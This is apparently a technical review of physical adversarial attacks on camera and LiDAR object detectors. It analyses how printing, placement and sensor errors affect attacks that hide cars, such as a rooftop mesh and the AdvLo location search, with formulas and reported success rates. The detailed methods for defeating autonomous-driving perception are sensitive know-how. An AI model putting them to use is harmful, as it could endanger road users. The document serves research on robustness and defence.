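# Robustness of physical adversarial attacks to placement error and manufacturing noise

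## The errors between a computed attack and what a detector receives

A physical adversarial attack is a change to real objects, computed to make a machine-learning model err when a sensor captures the scene. The change may be an adversarial patch, which is a printed or cut pattern placed on or near an object to mislead a camera-based model. It may also be an adversarial object, whose three-dimensional shape is computed to make a detector err. Research began with edited images, in which Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2014. Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2017 that it could carry over into the physical world. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a 2023 survey by Wang, Liu and colleagues, covers more than 100 studies. The computation behind such an attack is exact, but making the pattern or object, placing it and recording it with a sensor each add some error.

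In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?* (2021), Zhu, Miao and colleagues showed how much such errors can matter. They tested an adversarial object that sits on the roof of a car and hides the car from a vehicle behind it. The vehicle behind uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a set of 3D points called a point cloud. The detector missed the car in 77% of 200 recorded scans when the object was exactly at its computed position, but in only 43% when the object was 15 cm away. The object was about 70 cm wide, so this was an error of about a fifth of its width, which a person strapping cargo to a roof could easily make. Distorting the shape by 5 cm without moving the object reduced the success rate to 54%. A second attack, which needs only some reflecting object near a few chosen positions, fell from 82% to 78% under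 the same 15 cm shift, apparently because those positions lie inside wider adversarial regions where the attack still works.

Zhu and colleagues made these shifts in software by adding points to recorded scans, without placing physical objects on a roof. Because only the position changed, the test isolates its effect, but it leaves out every other error that arises between a design and a detector.

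### Edited data and made objects

In the original, digital sense, an adversarial example is an input x with a small change δ, of size below some limit ε, that makes a model f give a different answer (f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)). An attacker who can write to the image file can apply exactly the δ they computed. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* that such an attack is computed and tested under the same conditions.

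The LiDAR equivalent is to add, move or delete points in a recorded cloud. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), who designed the rooftop object, observed in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* that a real sensor may be unable to produce the edited cloud, because its lasers fire at fixed angles and light travels in straight lines. They therefore deformed a surface mesh of 320 triangles and generated the points by calculating where the beams of a Velodyne HDL-64E, the sensor used to record their data, would strike it.

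Wang, Liu and colleagues write the input a model receives in a physical attack as x + R(M(δ), c), where M is manufacture, R is the sensor's recording of the result, and c is the conditions at the time, such as light and distance. The plus sign is imprecise, since a patch covers what is behind it and does not add to it. The formula also lacks a term for placement, a serious omission, as the rooftop object shows. Adding a placement step P gives x + R(P(M(δ)), c). Errors enter at M, P and R, and are separate from the conditions c.

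### How a detector arrives at its boxes

Camera and LiDAR detectors produce candidate boxes, each with a position, a size, a confidence score and usually a class such as "car". LiDAR boxes also have an orientation. In a camera detector, a neural network turns the pixels into a coarser grid of features. Dense detectors such as RetinaNet score every location on that grid, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose a smaller set of regions and then score those.

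A point cloud has no built-in grid, and a LiDAR detector's response to error depends on how it organises the points. Some detectors sort them into small boxes of space called voxels, some flatten the cloud into a map, and some work on the points directly. PIXOR, the detector in the rooftop tests, records in its standard form only whether each voxel contains a point. Moving a point within its voxel therefore leaves the input unchanged, but moving it across a border can change the input abruptly. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) explains the effect of displacement on its own attack in the same way: if the added points shift by more than one cell's width, they may count towards a different cell from the intended one.

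The detector then discards every box whose confidence falls below a detection threshold, which was 0.7 in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. A hiding attack, which makes a detector miss an object that is present, has to push the confidence of every box around its target below this threshold. The usual test of whether a box belongs to the target is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Zhu and colleagues counted any box with an IoU above 0.1 as relevant and used the highest confidence among them. Attacks that leave this confidence at 0.69 and at 0.2 both succeed, but the first has almost no room for error, while the second can lose much of its effect and still hide the object.

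Tu and colleagues' attack hid 32.3% of vehicles from PointRCNN, compared with 77.3% from PIXOR. They hypothesize that detectors that propose more boxes are harder to fool, and PointRCNN uses every point as the starting place for a box. The attack's success rate against PointRCNN was near zero close to the sensor, where a car returns many points, which fits this hypothesis.

Classification and segmentation often appear in the same literature as detection. Classification gives one label to a whole image or point cloud and draws no boxes. Segmentation labels every pixel or point, so hiding a car from a segmentation model means getting its points relabelled, typically as ground. Detection can also depend on segmentation. The LiDAR system in Baidu's Apollo 3.0 driving software segments the points first and then builds boxes from the result. In *Adversarial Attacks against LiDAR Semantic Segmentation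 in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2021) hid 77% of vehicles from Apollo's detector by attacking the segmentation step.

### Where each error enters

The first error is manufacturing error, the difference between the computed colour or shape and the real one. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured it by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning it. The median colour had an error of 14.4 on the ΔE00 scale of perceived colour difference, where one unit is roughly the smallest difference people can see. One colour in twenty was off by more than 24.9. Average chroma, the strength of the colours, fell from 60.1 to 32.7. These figures come from one printer and printing surface and include the scanner's own error, but the differences are far too large for the scanner to be the main cause. Attackers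 can penalise unprintable colours while computing a patch, but the printer's resolution and the paper still affect how much fine detail survives.

Error sizes for cutting and 3D printing are harder to find. Zhu and colleagues chose the 5 cm distortion in the rooftop test to represent manufacturing error and imprecise LiDAR scans together. An ordinary 3D printer is accurate to within about a millimetre, so 5 cm is a better model of scan noise or the error in a shape bent out of cardboard than of the error in a careful print.

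Placement error is the difference between the computed position or angle and the real one. Zhu and colleagues tested shifts of up to 40 cm in their detection study and up to 30 cm in their segmentation study. They mention wind as one cause, since some of their objects were hovering drones. Turning a 70 cm object by 10 degrees moves the middle of each side by about 6 cm. The target position is also uncertain. Tu and colleagues placed their object relative to the centre of a car's roof, and they estimated that centre by fitting a model car to whatever points the LiDAR had returned.

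Capture error is the difference between a physical object and the data a sensor records of it. For cameras, it includes noise, colour processing and, most importantly, limited resolution. Shrestha and colleagues used a 2 m decal of 256 by 256 design elements, seen from the air at 5.6 cm of ground per pixel. Each pixel spans about seven elements, so the decal is about 36 pixels wide in the image and any finer detail is lost. Capture error also varies between cameras. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing the camera strongly affected whether a patch kept working.

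LiDAR adds its own measurement errors. Both 2021 studies by Zhu and colleagues used an Ouster OS1-64 and state its precision as 1.5 to 5 cm. Ouster's data sheet for one revision of the sensor gives a scatter of ±1 cm at 1 to 20 m, ±2 cm at 20 to 50 m and ±5 cm beyond that, for dark matt surfaces. It lists range accuracy, the steady offset from the true distance, separately as ±3 cm, or ±10 cm on retroreflectors such as road signs. A later data sheet, Ouster's *OS1 Mid-Range High-Resolution Imaging Lidar*, narrows the scatter to between ±0.5 and ±3 cm. The sensor also detects nothing between its beams, and the gaps widen with distance. In Zhu and colleagues' outdoor trial, each drone, one of them with a cardboard sheet hanging below it, returned only three to five points.

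Within 20 m, a 15 cm misplacement is about fifteen times the scatter in a range reading. Scatter moves each point separately along its beam and changes from scan to scan, whereas misplacing an object shifts all of its points together, and the shift lasts until someone moves the object.

### Errors and viewing conditions

Viewpoint, distance and weather also change what the sensor records, but they are not errors in making or placing the attack. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) separates viewing conditions from these errors at installation, after which the patch is fixed and the attacker does not fully control the camera's position or distance. The paper defines the patch's operational envelope as the set of viewing conditions under which the installed patch still works.

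Experiments often combine errors with changes in viewing conditions, starting when the attack is computed. Many attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises an attack for its average success over a chosen distribution of distortions. The ranges that Wang, Yao and colleagues list as typical include small translations for the pattern's location, random noise, brightness changes for lighting, and scaling from 0.25 to 1.25 for distance. The translations represent placement error, the noise represents capture error, and the brightness and scaling changes represent viewing conditions. An attack that succeeds on average may still be weak against any one of these distortions.

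In physical trials, the errors occur together and are hard to separate. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes tests of printed patches, 24 cm square, at different distances and angles. Every photograph in such a test combines the printer's colour error with the effects of viewpoint, so a patch that fails at long range may fail because of distance alone or because distance acted on a pattern that printing had already weakened. Separating the causes would take a second set of photographs with a better or worse print. Repeating trials in this way is laborious, as Yuan and Zhang note, and sometimes unsafe on roads. Digital tests avoid the labour, but they can overstate a patch's effectiveness by keeping it face-on to the camera when a real one would be slanted or too small to read.

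Failures can also be distributed in different ways under the same average. If an attack works 43% of the time across many random misplacements, each installation might work in 43% of frames, or 43% of installations might work in every frame and the rest in none. An attacker who can check the result before leaving would much prefer the second case.

### Access to the model

Studies differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals and can compute gradients, which measure how each small change to the design would alter the output. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the results, and must search by trial and error. Tu and colleagues ran a black-box search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best shape from each round and generates new candidates from the old ones. They did this partly because PIXOR's yes-or-no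 voxels block gradients from reaching the points. White-box and black-box attacks performed about equally well on a variant of PIXOR that allows both.

Both kinds of access assume that the attacker can reach the target model. An attacker who can't must compute the attack against a substitute and hope it transfers. The attack can then fail because the two models differ, even if the object is made and placed perfectly. An object that hid 77.3% of cars from one PIXOR model hid 53.9% from a second PIXOR trained from a different random start, and 8.2% from another detector, PointPillar.

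### What a success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack achieves its goal, but the definition of a trial varies between studies. In one run of the segmentation study, Zhu and colleagues set three pieces of cardboard around a parked car and drove a LiDAR towards it, recording 70 frames. They measured success by the share of target points that received the label the attacker wanted, which averaged 97.7%. The car disappeared completely in 54 of the 70 frames, a success rate of 77% if each frame is a trial. If the whole drive counts as one trial and the car must stay hidden throughout, the success rate is zero. This strictest count may understate the attack's effect, because in the other 16 frames only five to ten points still carried the vehicle label, and a system like Apollo's discards clusters with very few points.

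Attack success rates can look similar even when studies define success differently. Tu and colleagues counted vehicles that the detector found before the attack and missed afterwards. They required an IoU above 0.7 for a detection, so an attack could also succeed by shifting the box out of position. Zhu and colleagues required every box near the car to fall below the confidence threshold. Both report about 77% for the rooftop object with no error added, but because their criteria differ, the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Camera studies use other measures as well. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) lists in one table a patch that forced a chosen label on a classifier 98 to 99% of the time and another that cut a person detector's average precision from 100% to 25.5%. Average precision summarises a detector's hits and false alarms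 over all confidence thresholds, and there is no simple way to convert it into a share of people missed.

Detectors miss some vehicles even without an attack, so Shrestha and colleagues count only vehicles that the model found in the clean image and subtract the misses caused by an ordinary decal of the same size. In one of their simulated runs, RetinaNet missed 5.3% of vehicles carrying the adversarial decal and 3.4% of those carrying the ordinary one, so most of the apparent success came from having any decal on the roof.

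The number of frames can also be misleading. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports a 3D-printed object that went undetected in all 36 frames from a passing car. Those frames show one print in one position, so they are close to a single trial for manufacturing and placement error. Shrestha and colleagues similarly calculate their uncertainty over vehicles rather than over repeated views of the same vehicle, and they had three test vehicles.

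## Mathematical analysis of how much error an attack can tolerate

To set up a physical attack, an attacker chooses a list of numbers, p: the position and angle of a patch or object, its shape and its colours. Let A be the set of all values of p for which the attack works while the rest of the scene stays fixed. The attacker aims for p and gets p + e, where e is the combined manufacturing and placement error, so the probability of success is

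S(p) = P(p + e ∈ A).

Capture error changes from frame to frame, so "works" here has to mean something like "works in most frames".

An adversarial region is a connected part of A, meaning that one can move between any two of its points without the attack failing along the way. A may consist of one region, several separate regions, or isolated points. When errors vary continuously, the probability of hitting one exact point is zero, so an attack that works only at isolated points is useless in practice.

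As an example with invented numbers, suppose that only the position along one line matters and that the error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 10 cm. If the region extends a distance r either side of the target, then S = 2Φ(r/σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The success rate is about 95% for r = 20 cm and about 16% for r = 2 cm. S depends only on the ratio r/σ, so an attacker who reduced σ to 1 cm would also succeed about 95% of the time with the narrower region.

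The success rate depends on where the attacker aims as well as on the width of the region. In the 40 cm region, an attacker who aims 15 cm off centre succeeds 69% of the time, and one who aims at the edge succeeds 50%. A search that stops as soon as the attack works tends to stop near an edge.

### Several axes and several objects

An attack is less likely to succeed when several placement coordinates must be within tolerance at once. If the errors along three axes are independent and the tolerated region is a box extending 20 cm in each direction from its center, the success rate is 0.954³, or 87%. For a box extending 2 cm in each direction, it is 0.4%. If three objects must each land in their own box, the success rate is 66% with the larger boxes and about one in 16 million with the smaller ones.

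Real attacks can do better or worse than these products. Errors are often shared, as when an attacker misjudges the position of a car and measures every object from it, which shifts all the objects together. An attack may also have more objects than it needs. If any two of the three are enough, the wide boxes give 95% again.

The success rate also depends on the shape of the region of tolerable error. Suppose the attack fails only when the error crosses one flat boundary, a distance m away. If the errors on each axis are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the success rate is Φ(m/σ) for any number of axes, because only the component of the error perpendicular to the boundary affects the outcome. For a box-shaped region, each added axis lowers the success rate.

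### Optimising for average success

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced EOT to make attacks on image classifiers tolerate distortion. An ordinary attack looks for an altered image x′ that maximises log P(y | x′), the log-probability of the label y that the attacker wants. EOT puts a random distortion t, drawn from a chosen distribution T, between the image and the model:

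maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))] over x′, subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε.

Both averages are over t, and d measures how different the altered and original images look after the distortion. In practice, Athalye and colleagues subtracted λ times the average difference from the objective instead of enforcing the limit exactly.

We can see why this leads towards the middle of a region by replacing the log-probability with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and letting t be a placement error. The objective is then S(p). In the one-dimensional example, S is highest at the centre because moving the target towards either edge puts more placements outside that edge than it brings inside the other. The attacker can usually change the pattern as well as the target position, so EOT can also widen the region. The logarithm adds some incentive to widen it, because one distortion that leaves y with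 a probability of 1% lowers the objective far more than several distortions near 90% can offset.

Athalye and colleagues found that tolerating a wider distribution of distortions generally requires a larger change to the image. The classifier gave their flat images, optimised for rotations up to 22.5 degrees and modest changes of scale, brightness and noise, the chosen label in 96.4% of simulated distortions. For rendered 3D objects that had to work from any angle, the average was 83.4%, even though the colour change per pixel was about a hundred times larger. If the limit on the change is too tight or the distribution too wide, no solution exists. For example, no change to an image can work against a distortion that replaces every pixel at random.

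EOT also converges more slowly than an ordinary attack. The computer can't evaluate the average exactly, so it estimates the average at each step from a sample of rendered views (40 for the 3D objects). Halving the sampling noise takes four times as many views. Because rendering was slow, Athalye and colleagues reused up to 80% of the views from one step to the next.

The protection covers only the errors in T. Athalye and colleagues state that the method gives no guarantee outside the chosen distribution, and they added colour errors to it for printed objects. If an attacker samples shifts of up to 5 cm and the resulting attack tolerates exactly that range, it will succeed only 38% of the time when the real error has a standard deviation of 10 cm. Yuan and Zhang point out that training with EOT also does not establish how one fixed patch will behave after installation.

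Even inside T, a high average success rate can hide areas where the attack always fails. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) used an extended version of EOT to find 24 regions of rotation, scaling and shear in which a handwritten-digit classifier went wrong. The average success rate across them was 95.5%. The paper then tested the corner of each region nearest the unaltered image, using a box a tenth as long as the region in each dimension. In 14 of the 24 corners the success rate was below 50%, and in 9 it was zero. With three dimensions, such a corner is a thousandth of the region's volume, so it barely affects the average. But an attacker whose errors lean consistently in one direction could land in that corner every time.

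Dimitrov and colleagues' own method starts with a box around known adversarial examples and shrinks it until a verifier, a program that bounds the network's output over the whole box, proves that every point inside is adversarial. The method found 44 such regions in the same setting. The proofs cover small networks and images, and do not yet scale to the networks used in vehicles.

### Penalising a steep gradient

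An attacker can also look for tolerance without sampling. Let L(p) be a loss that is lower when the attack is stronger, and suppose the attack works while L stays below a threshold τ. For a small error e, a first-order expansion gives

L(p + e) ≈ L(p) + ∇L(p)·e,

where the gradient ∇L(p) lists how fast the loss changes along each axis. The last term can be no larger than ‖∇L(p)‖ ‖e‖. For random errors of standard deviation σ on each axis, its own standard deviation is σ‖∇L(p)‖. Both facts suggest minimising

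L(p) + η‖∇L(p)‖,

where η stands for the size of error the attacker expects. Zhu and colleagues included a gradient penalty on object positions, with η = 0.1, in their LiDAR segmentation attack.

The same expansion gives a rough tolerance of (τ − L(p)) / ‖∇L(p)‖. With a detection threshold τ of 0.7 and an assumed rise in confidence of 0.02 per centimetre of misplacement, an attack that leaves the car's confidence at 0.2 can be misplaced by up to 25 cm, while one that leaves it at 0.69 can be misplaced by only 0.5 cm.

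The expansion breaks down at the bottom of a smooth dip in the loss, where the gradient is zero whether the dip is 2 cm or 2 m across. The penalty is therefore the same for a narrow dip as for a wide one. The width first matters in the next term, ½eᵀHe, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. EOT accounts for this curvature because it evaluates the loss at displaced positions. The expansion also breaks down for the many attack losses that stay at zero once the attack succeeds, because the gradient on such a plateau is zero however near the edge is.

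For larger errors, a straight line no longer fits the loss. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) compared ways of finding the worst combination of rotation, up to 30 degrees, and shift, up to about 10% of the image's width, with no other change to the image. A standard classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, was right on 92.6% of unaltered images. Its accuracy fell to 62.7% when the search followed the gradient for 200 steps, to 20.1% when it tried ten random combinations, and to 2.8% when it covered a full grid. The gradient search stopped at shallow local peaks, of which the loss had many, so the gradient at one angle evidently did not reliably predict the loss a few degrees away.

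An object detector's output can jump when its input changes slightly. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, studied a landing system that finds the corners of a runway and calculates the aircraft's position from them. The system keeps only the box with the highest confidence, so a tiny rotation can change the answer abruptly by changing which box it keeps. On 100 images, gradient search over the camera's roll angle did no better than random search, while a method that repeatedly divides the whole range of angles and contrasts found worse failures. That method's theoretical guarantee requires a limit K on how steep the loss gets anywhere in the range. With such a limit, a safe distance of (τ − L(p))/K would replace the local tolerance above. No such K exists if the system switches to a different box, so Theau and Ducoffe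 exclude shifts of the image from their analysis.

### Coarse and fine patterns

How quickly the loss changes with position depends partly on the scale of the pattern. Suppose the pattern is a set of stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave with a period of L pixels, and the model multiplies the image by a fixed template of the same stripes and sums the result. Shifting the stripes by s pixels perpendicular to their length multiplies the response by cos(2πs/L), which is also the correlation between the pattern and its shifted copy. When L = 4, a one-pixel shift reduces the response to zero, and a two-pixel shift reverses its sign, so the pattern pushes the model the wrong way. When L = 40, a one-pixel shift preserves 99% of the response.

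The stripes keep 90% of the response when shifted by up to about 7% of their period, which is 0.3 pixels for the fine stripes and 2.9 for the coarse ones. Any pattern is a sum of such waves, and the fraction of the response it retains is the average of their cosines, weighted by the power in each wave. A total variation (TV) penalty, which discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, moves that power towards long periods. Attackers mostly add it to make patches smooth and printable, but it should also make them somewhat more tolerant of shifts.

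Rotation affects large patches more than small ones because points farther from the centre move farther. Turning a patch by 10 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from its centre by about 17 pixels. Where that movement runs across the stripes, even the 40-pixel pattern has a correlation of about −0.9 with its template, although the area near the centre is almost unaffected.

The argument has a limit because most camera detectors are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small templates at every position in the image. If a whole patch shifts by a few pixels, the templates respond to it much as they did before, and even fine stripes can keep their effect. Alignment matters when the pattern has to line up with something that did not move with it, such as the edge of the object underneath, a second patch, or the detector's grid.

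### Grid cells

A grid that records only whether each cell contains a point, such as PIXOR's, does not change if a shift keeps every point in its cell. If the cells have width w and a point is equally likely to lie anywhere in its cell, a shift of s along one axis leaves it there with probability 1 − s/w. With 20 cm cells and a 5 cm shift, that probability is 75%, or 42% if the point moves 5 cm along all three axes. If an attacker can aim a point at the centre of a cell, the point can move up to 10 cm along each axis without leaving the cell.

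Detectors that record more about each cell absorb error only partially. Baidu's Apollo, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, flattens the points onto the ground plane and computes eight features for each cell. Raising an object slightly therefore never moves its points to another cell, but moving them inside a cell may still change some of the features. Many camera networks absorb error in a similar way through max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small block of features. The output stays the same while the largest value moves within its block, but can change suddenly when that value crosses into the next block.

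### Evidence that adversarial images fill regions

Most research on the shape of adversarial regions concerns pixel values. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) tested early sceptics' suspicion that adversarial images were isolated points which only a guided search could reach. It added random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, with 100 random draws per image at each noise level. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original adversarial change before all the images lost their wrong labels. The correctly classified originals were even more stable. Large ImageNet photographs usually kept their labels in nearly all of the draws or in almost none, so the averages combine very stable attacks with very fragile ones.

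*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr et al., 2017) measured how many independent directions of change to an image lead to an error. On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, an average of 44 mutually perpendicular changes fooled a simple network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of these changes, at the same overall size, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For convolutional networks, which are more similar to camera detectors, an average of only 15 directions fooled the first network and 2 also fooled the second.

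If an attack needs only a fraction α of the effect that the best direction would have, up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions will work. At α = 0.15, that allows 44 directions. An attack that overshoots the decision boundary by a wide margin can therefore err in many directions and still succeed.

These results fit a simple half-space model of errors. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) starts from a linear model, for which all the errors lie beyond one flat boundary. If random noise of standard deviation σ on each pixel value causes errors at a rate μ, the boundary is at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original image. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts it at 0.23, whatever the number of dimensions. At that noise level, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 dimensions, is 5.54 away from the original,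 more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks roughly followed this relationship. In two-dimensional slices through image space, the errors found by noise and by attack lay in the same connected region. The fit is loose for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246 and a targeted attack found one at 0.189, but an attack that could choose any wrong label found one at 0.024.

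*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* proves that every image in a region is adversarial, whereas the noise tests could only check samples. For one CIFAR-10 network, a region typically contains about 10⁵⁷³ images. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so assuming the usual 256 levels for each, the region allows an average of only about one and a half levels per value, which makes it very thin along each axis.

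### From pixels to positions

None of this shows that an attack will still work when the object is misplaced. Position, angle and size are described by only a few numbers, so varying them produces images that form a low-dimensional curved surface within the space of all images. Even a large adversarial region may intersect that surface only in narrow patches.

Placement error also differs from pixel noise in that a shift changes all the pixels in a coordinated way. In the half-space picture, noise with a total length of 5.54 has a typical component of only 0.1 towards the boundary, because the rest points in irrelevant directions. A coordinated change of the same length could have a component of up to 5.54 in that direction, 55 times as much. A small shift can also change the pixels a lot if the pattern is fine. Moving the 4-pixel stripes by one pixel produces a difference 1.4 times as large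 as the pattern itself, compared with 0.16 times for the 40-pixel stripes.

Engstrom and colleagues' experiments support the distinction. In their tests, networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel were little or no better than standard networks at handling rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, the network trained this way was 6.0% accurate under the worst combination of rotation and shift, compared with 2.8% for the standard network. On handwritten digits, it did far worse than the standard network, with 1.2% accuracy compared with 26.0%.

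Work on angles and viewpoints also finds adversarial regions, but they are less regular. At a resolution of about 2 degrees, the angles that fooled Engstrom and colleagues' classifiers often formed several separate bands. An attacker who misses one band may land in another, so success need not fall steadily as the error grows. *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a method for growing adversarial regions outwards in the space of scene parameters such as angle and viewpoint, and reports that some lie inside regions where the network is otherwise highly confident. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) represents harmful viewpoints as a mixture of Gaussian distributions instead of single points.

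In those studies the viewpoint alone causes the error, with no patch or added object in the scene. For patches, the direct approach is to try every position. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) took this approach, pasting ten patches at every second pixel of 50,000 images.

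## Moving and deforming attack objects in recorded LiDAR scans

Moving added points within a recorded scan tests the effect of misplacing an attack object while the car, the street and the sensor noise stay the same. Zhu and colleagues used this approach to compare their method, AdvLo, with Tu and colleagues' rooftop object. The rooftop object relies on a computed shape, while AdvLo searches for positions where almost any reflecting object is enough for the attack to work.

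### A computed shape on the roof

Tu and colleagues start from a roughly spherical mesh with 162 corner points, called vertices. An optimiser moves the vertices and can also slide the whole mesh up to 10 cm horizontally. After each change, the beam simulation generates the points for the new surface, and the detector runs on the altered scan. The optimiser tries to minimise

Σ −IoU · log(1 − s) + λ · roughness,

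where the sum runs over the candidate boxes around the car, s is a box's confidence and IoU is its overlap with the car's true box. A box with a confidence of 0.9 contributes more than three times as much as an equally well-placed box at 0.5, so the optimiser concentrates on the most confident boxes that fit the car best. The roughness term penalises vertices that stick out from their neighbours.

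This loss does not account for a misplaced or misshapen object. The training does include some other kinds of variation, because Tu and colleagues wanted a single mesh that would hide any car. They optimised it on 6,864 cars from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings, and tested it on 6,544 others. Roofs differ in height and length, and the estimate of each roof's centre is uncertain, so a mesh that works on many cars must tolerate some variation in where it sits relative to the bodywork. They did not measure this tolerance, which is a by-product of using one mesh for many cars.

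Another of their experiments suggests how much changes in shape of a few centimetres can matter. They started from models of ordinary objects instead of a sphere and let each vertex move by at most 3 cm. An unaltered couch on the roof hid 23.3% of cars from PIXOR, and the altered couch hid 68.6%. For a canoe the rate rose from 26.9% to 59.5%, and for a chair only from 14.1% to 23.3%. The optimiser could also rotate each object freely and slide it by 10 cm, so reshaping does not account for the whole gain. Building errors of 3 cm could in principle cancel all of the reshaping, but random errors are unlikely to do so exactly.

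### A search for positions

AdvLo searches for adversarial locations, which are positions where adding almost any reflecting object pushes the detector towards error. It represents each object as a small random cluster of points, without modelling its shape, and looks for the smallest number of locations that will hide the car.

Let X be a set of locations, and let L(X) be the highest confidence among the boxes around the car when there is a cluster at every location in X. The attack succeeds when L(X) falls below the detection threshold of 0.7. Calculating L(X) requires only the detector's output, so AdvLo is a black-box attack.

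The search begins with random probing, which draws Q random locations from a 4 m by 4 m by 1 m space above the car and records L(X). It repeats this 1,000 times with fresh locations and keeps the sets that gave the lowest confidence. Zhu and colleagues varied Q from 20 to 50, far more objects than anyone could conveniently place around a car, so the next step is to find which locations in a set cause the drop in confidence.

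Every location in the set X receives the same insertion score, exp(L₀ − L(X)), where L₀ is the car's confidence in the unaltered scan. This score measures how well the whole set works. To score locations individually, the search removes four at random, measures how much the confidence recovers, and repeats with other groups of four. A location's removal score is the average of exp(L(X − Xₙ) − L(X)) over the rounds in which it belonged to the removed group Xₙ. Its adversarial score is the product of its insertion and removal scores.

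In an invented example, a car's confidence is 0.90 in the original scan and 0.40 with the whole set in place. The insertion score is exp(0.50), or 1.65. If removing groups that contain a certain location always brings the confidence back to 0.60, that location's removal score is exp(0.20), or 1.22, and its adversarial score is 2.01. A location whose removal makes no difference has an adversarial score of 1.65. The ranking within a set depends only on the removal score, and the insertion score matters only for comparing locations from different sets.

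In the last step, the search prunes each of the sets it kept from the probing stage and returns the smallest. To prune a set, it drops the group of four whose removal leaves the lowest confidence, provided the car stays hidden. It then rebuilds the set from nothing, going through the remaining locations from highest score to lowest and keeping each one only if it reduces the confidence further. If the rebuilt set still hides the car, it replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats until the set stops changing.

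A faster version, AdvLo-EP, draws new candidates near the best locations found so far. Its success rates were almost the same as the basic version's, and it took about 45 seconds per car to reach 80% success. The basic version took 92 seconds, even with ten processes running in parallel.

With Q = 20, AdvLo hid 77% of cars, using an average of 3.1 locations. With Q = 50, it hid 93%, using an average of 5.3. More than half of the successful cases needed two locations or fewer, and about 70% needed three or fewer. Given these averages, the remaining 30% must have needed many more, somewhere between five and 14 each depending on Q. Those cars would be much harder to hide in practice, since an attacker would have to place an object at each location.

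Pruning ought to make the attack less tolerant of error. It removes spare objects and accepts any confidence below 0.7, so it can leave a set that barely works.

### Results of the shifts and distortions

Zhu and colleagues ran their error trials on 200 KITTI frames, with one target car in each and PIXOR as the detector. They placed a random cluster of four points, about 20 cm across, at each location AdvLo had found with Q = 30, and averaged the results over 100 random draws. They also ran Tu and colleagues' attack on the same frames. The table shows the share of cars hidden.

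| Attack | No added error | 15 cm shift | 20 cm shift | 5 cm distortion | 10 cm distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLo | 82% | 78% | 77% | 82% | 82% |
| Rooftop mesh | 77% | 43% | 40% | 54% | 48% |

The standard error of a rate measured on 200 frames is about three percentage points, so the mesh's losses are far too large to be chance. A 15 cm shift lowered its rate by 34 points, and a further 5 cm lowered it by only three more. The comparison includes no shift below 15 cm, so it does not show whether the mesh begins to fail at 2 cm or at 12 cm.

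Some of the mesh's remaining success may depend little on its computed shape. Tu and colleagues found that unaltered household objects on the roof also hid the car in 14% to 27% of cases. The displaced mesh still did better, although those objects were of different sizes and Tu and colleagues used a looser definition of success.

In a separate trial, Zhu and colleagues shifted AdvLo's clusters by 5 to 40 cm in random directions, and the success rate barely changed, even though 40 cm is twice the width of a cluster. They attribute this to the locations lying inside wider adversarial regions, which also appear in their maps of the space around each car.

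*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* used the same detector, PIXOR, with grid cells 10 cm wide. If Zhu and colleagues' cells were similar, a 15 cm shift would move practically every added point into a different cell. PIXOR would still miss the car despite the changed input, so the tolerance would have to come from the network responding in much the same way to points in neighbouring cells, rather than from a coarse grid.

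Despite such a flat curve, other results from the same study suggest that the positions matter and that a few points just anywhere above the car would not hide it. A direct random search for five working locations needed far more attempts than AdvLo did, and adding points in low-scoring areas slightly raised PIXOR's confidence score for the car.

However, the success rate can stay flat while the detector's confidence rises toward the detection threshold. Zhu and colleagues report success rates for the shifted clusters but not confidence scores, so it is unknown how far below the threshold the scores remained at 40 cm.

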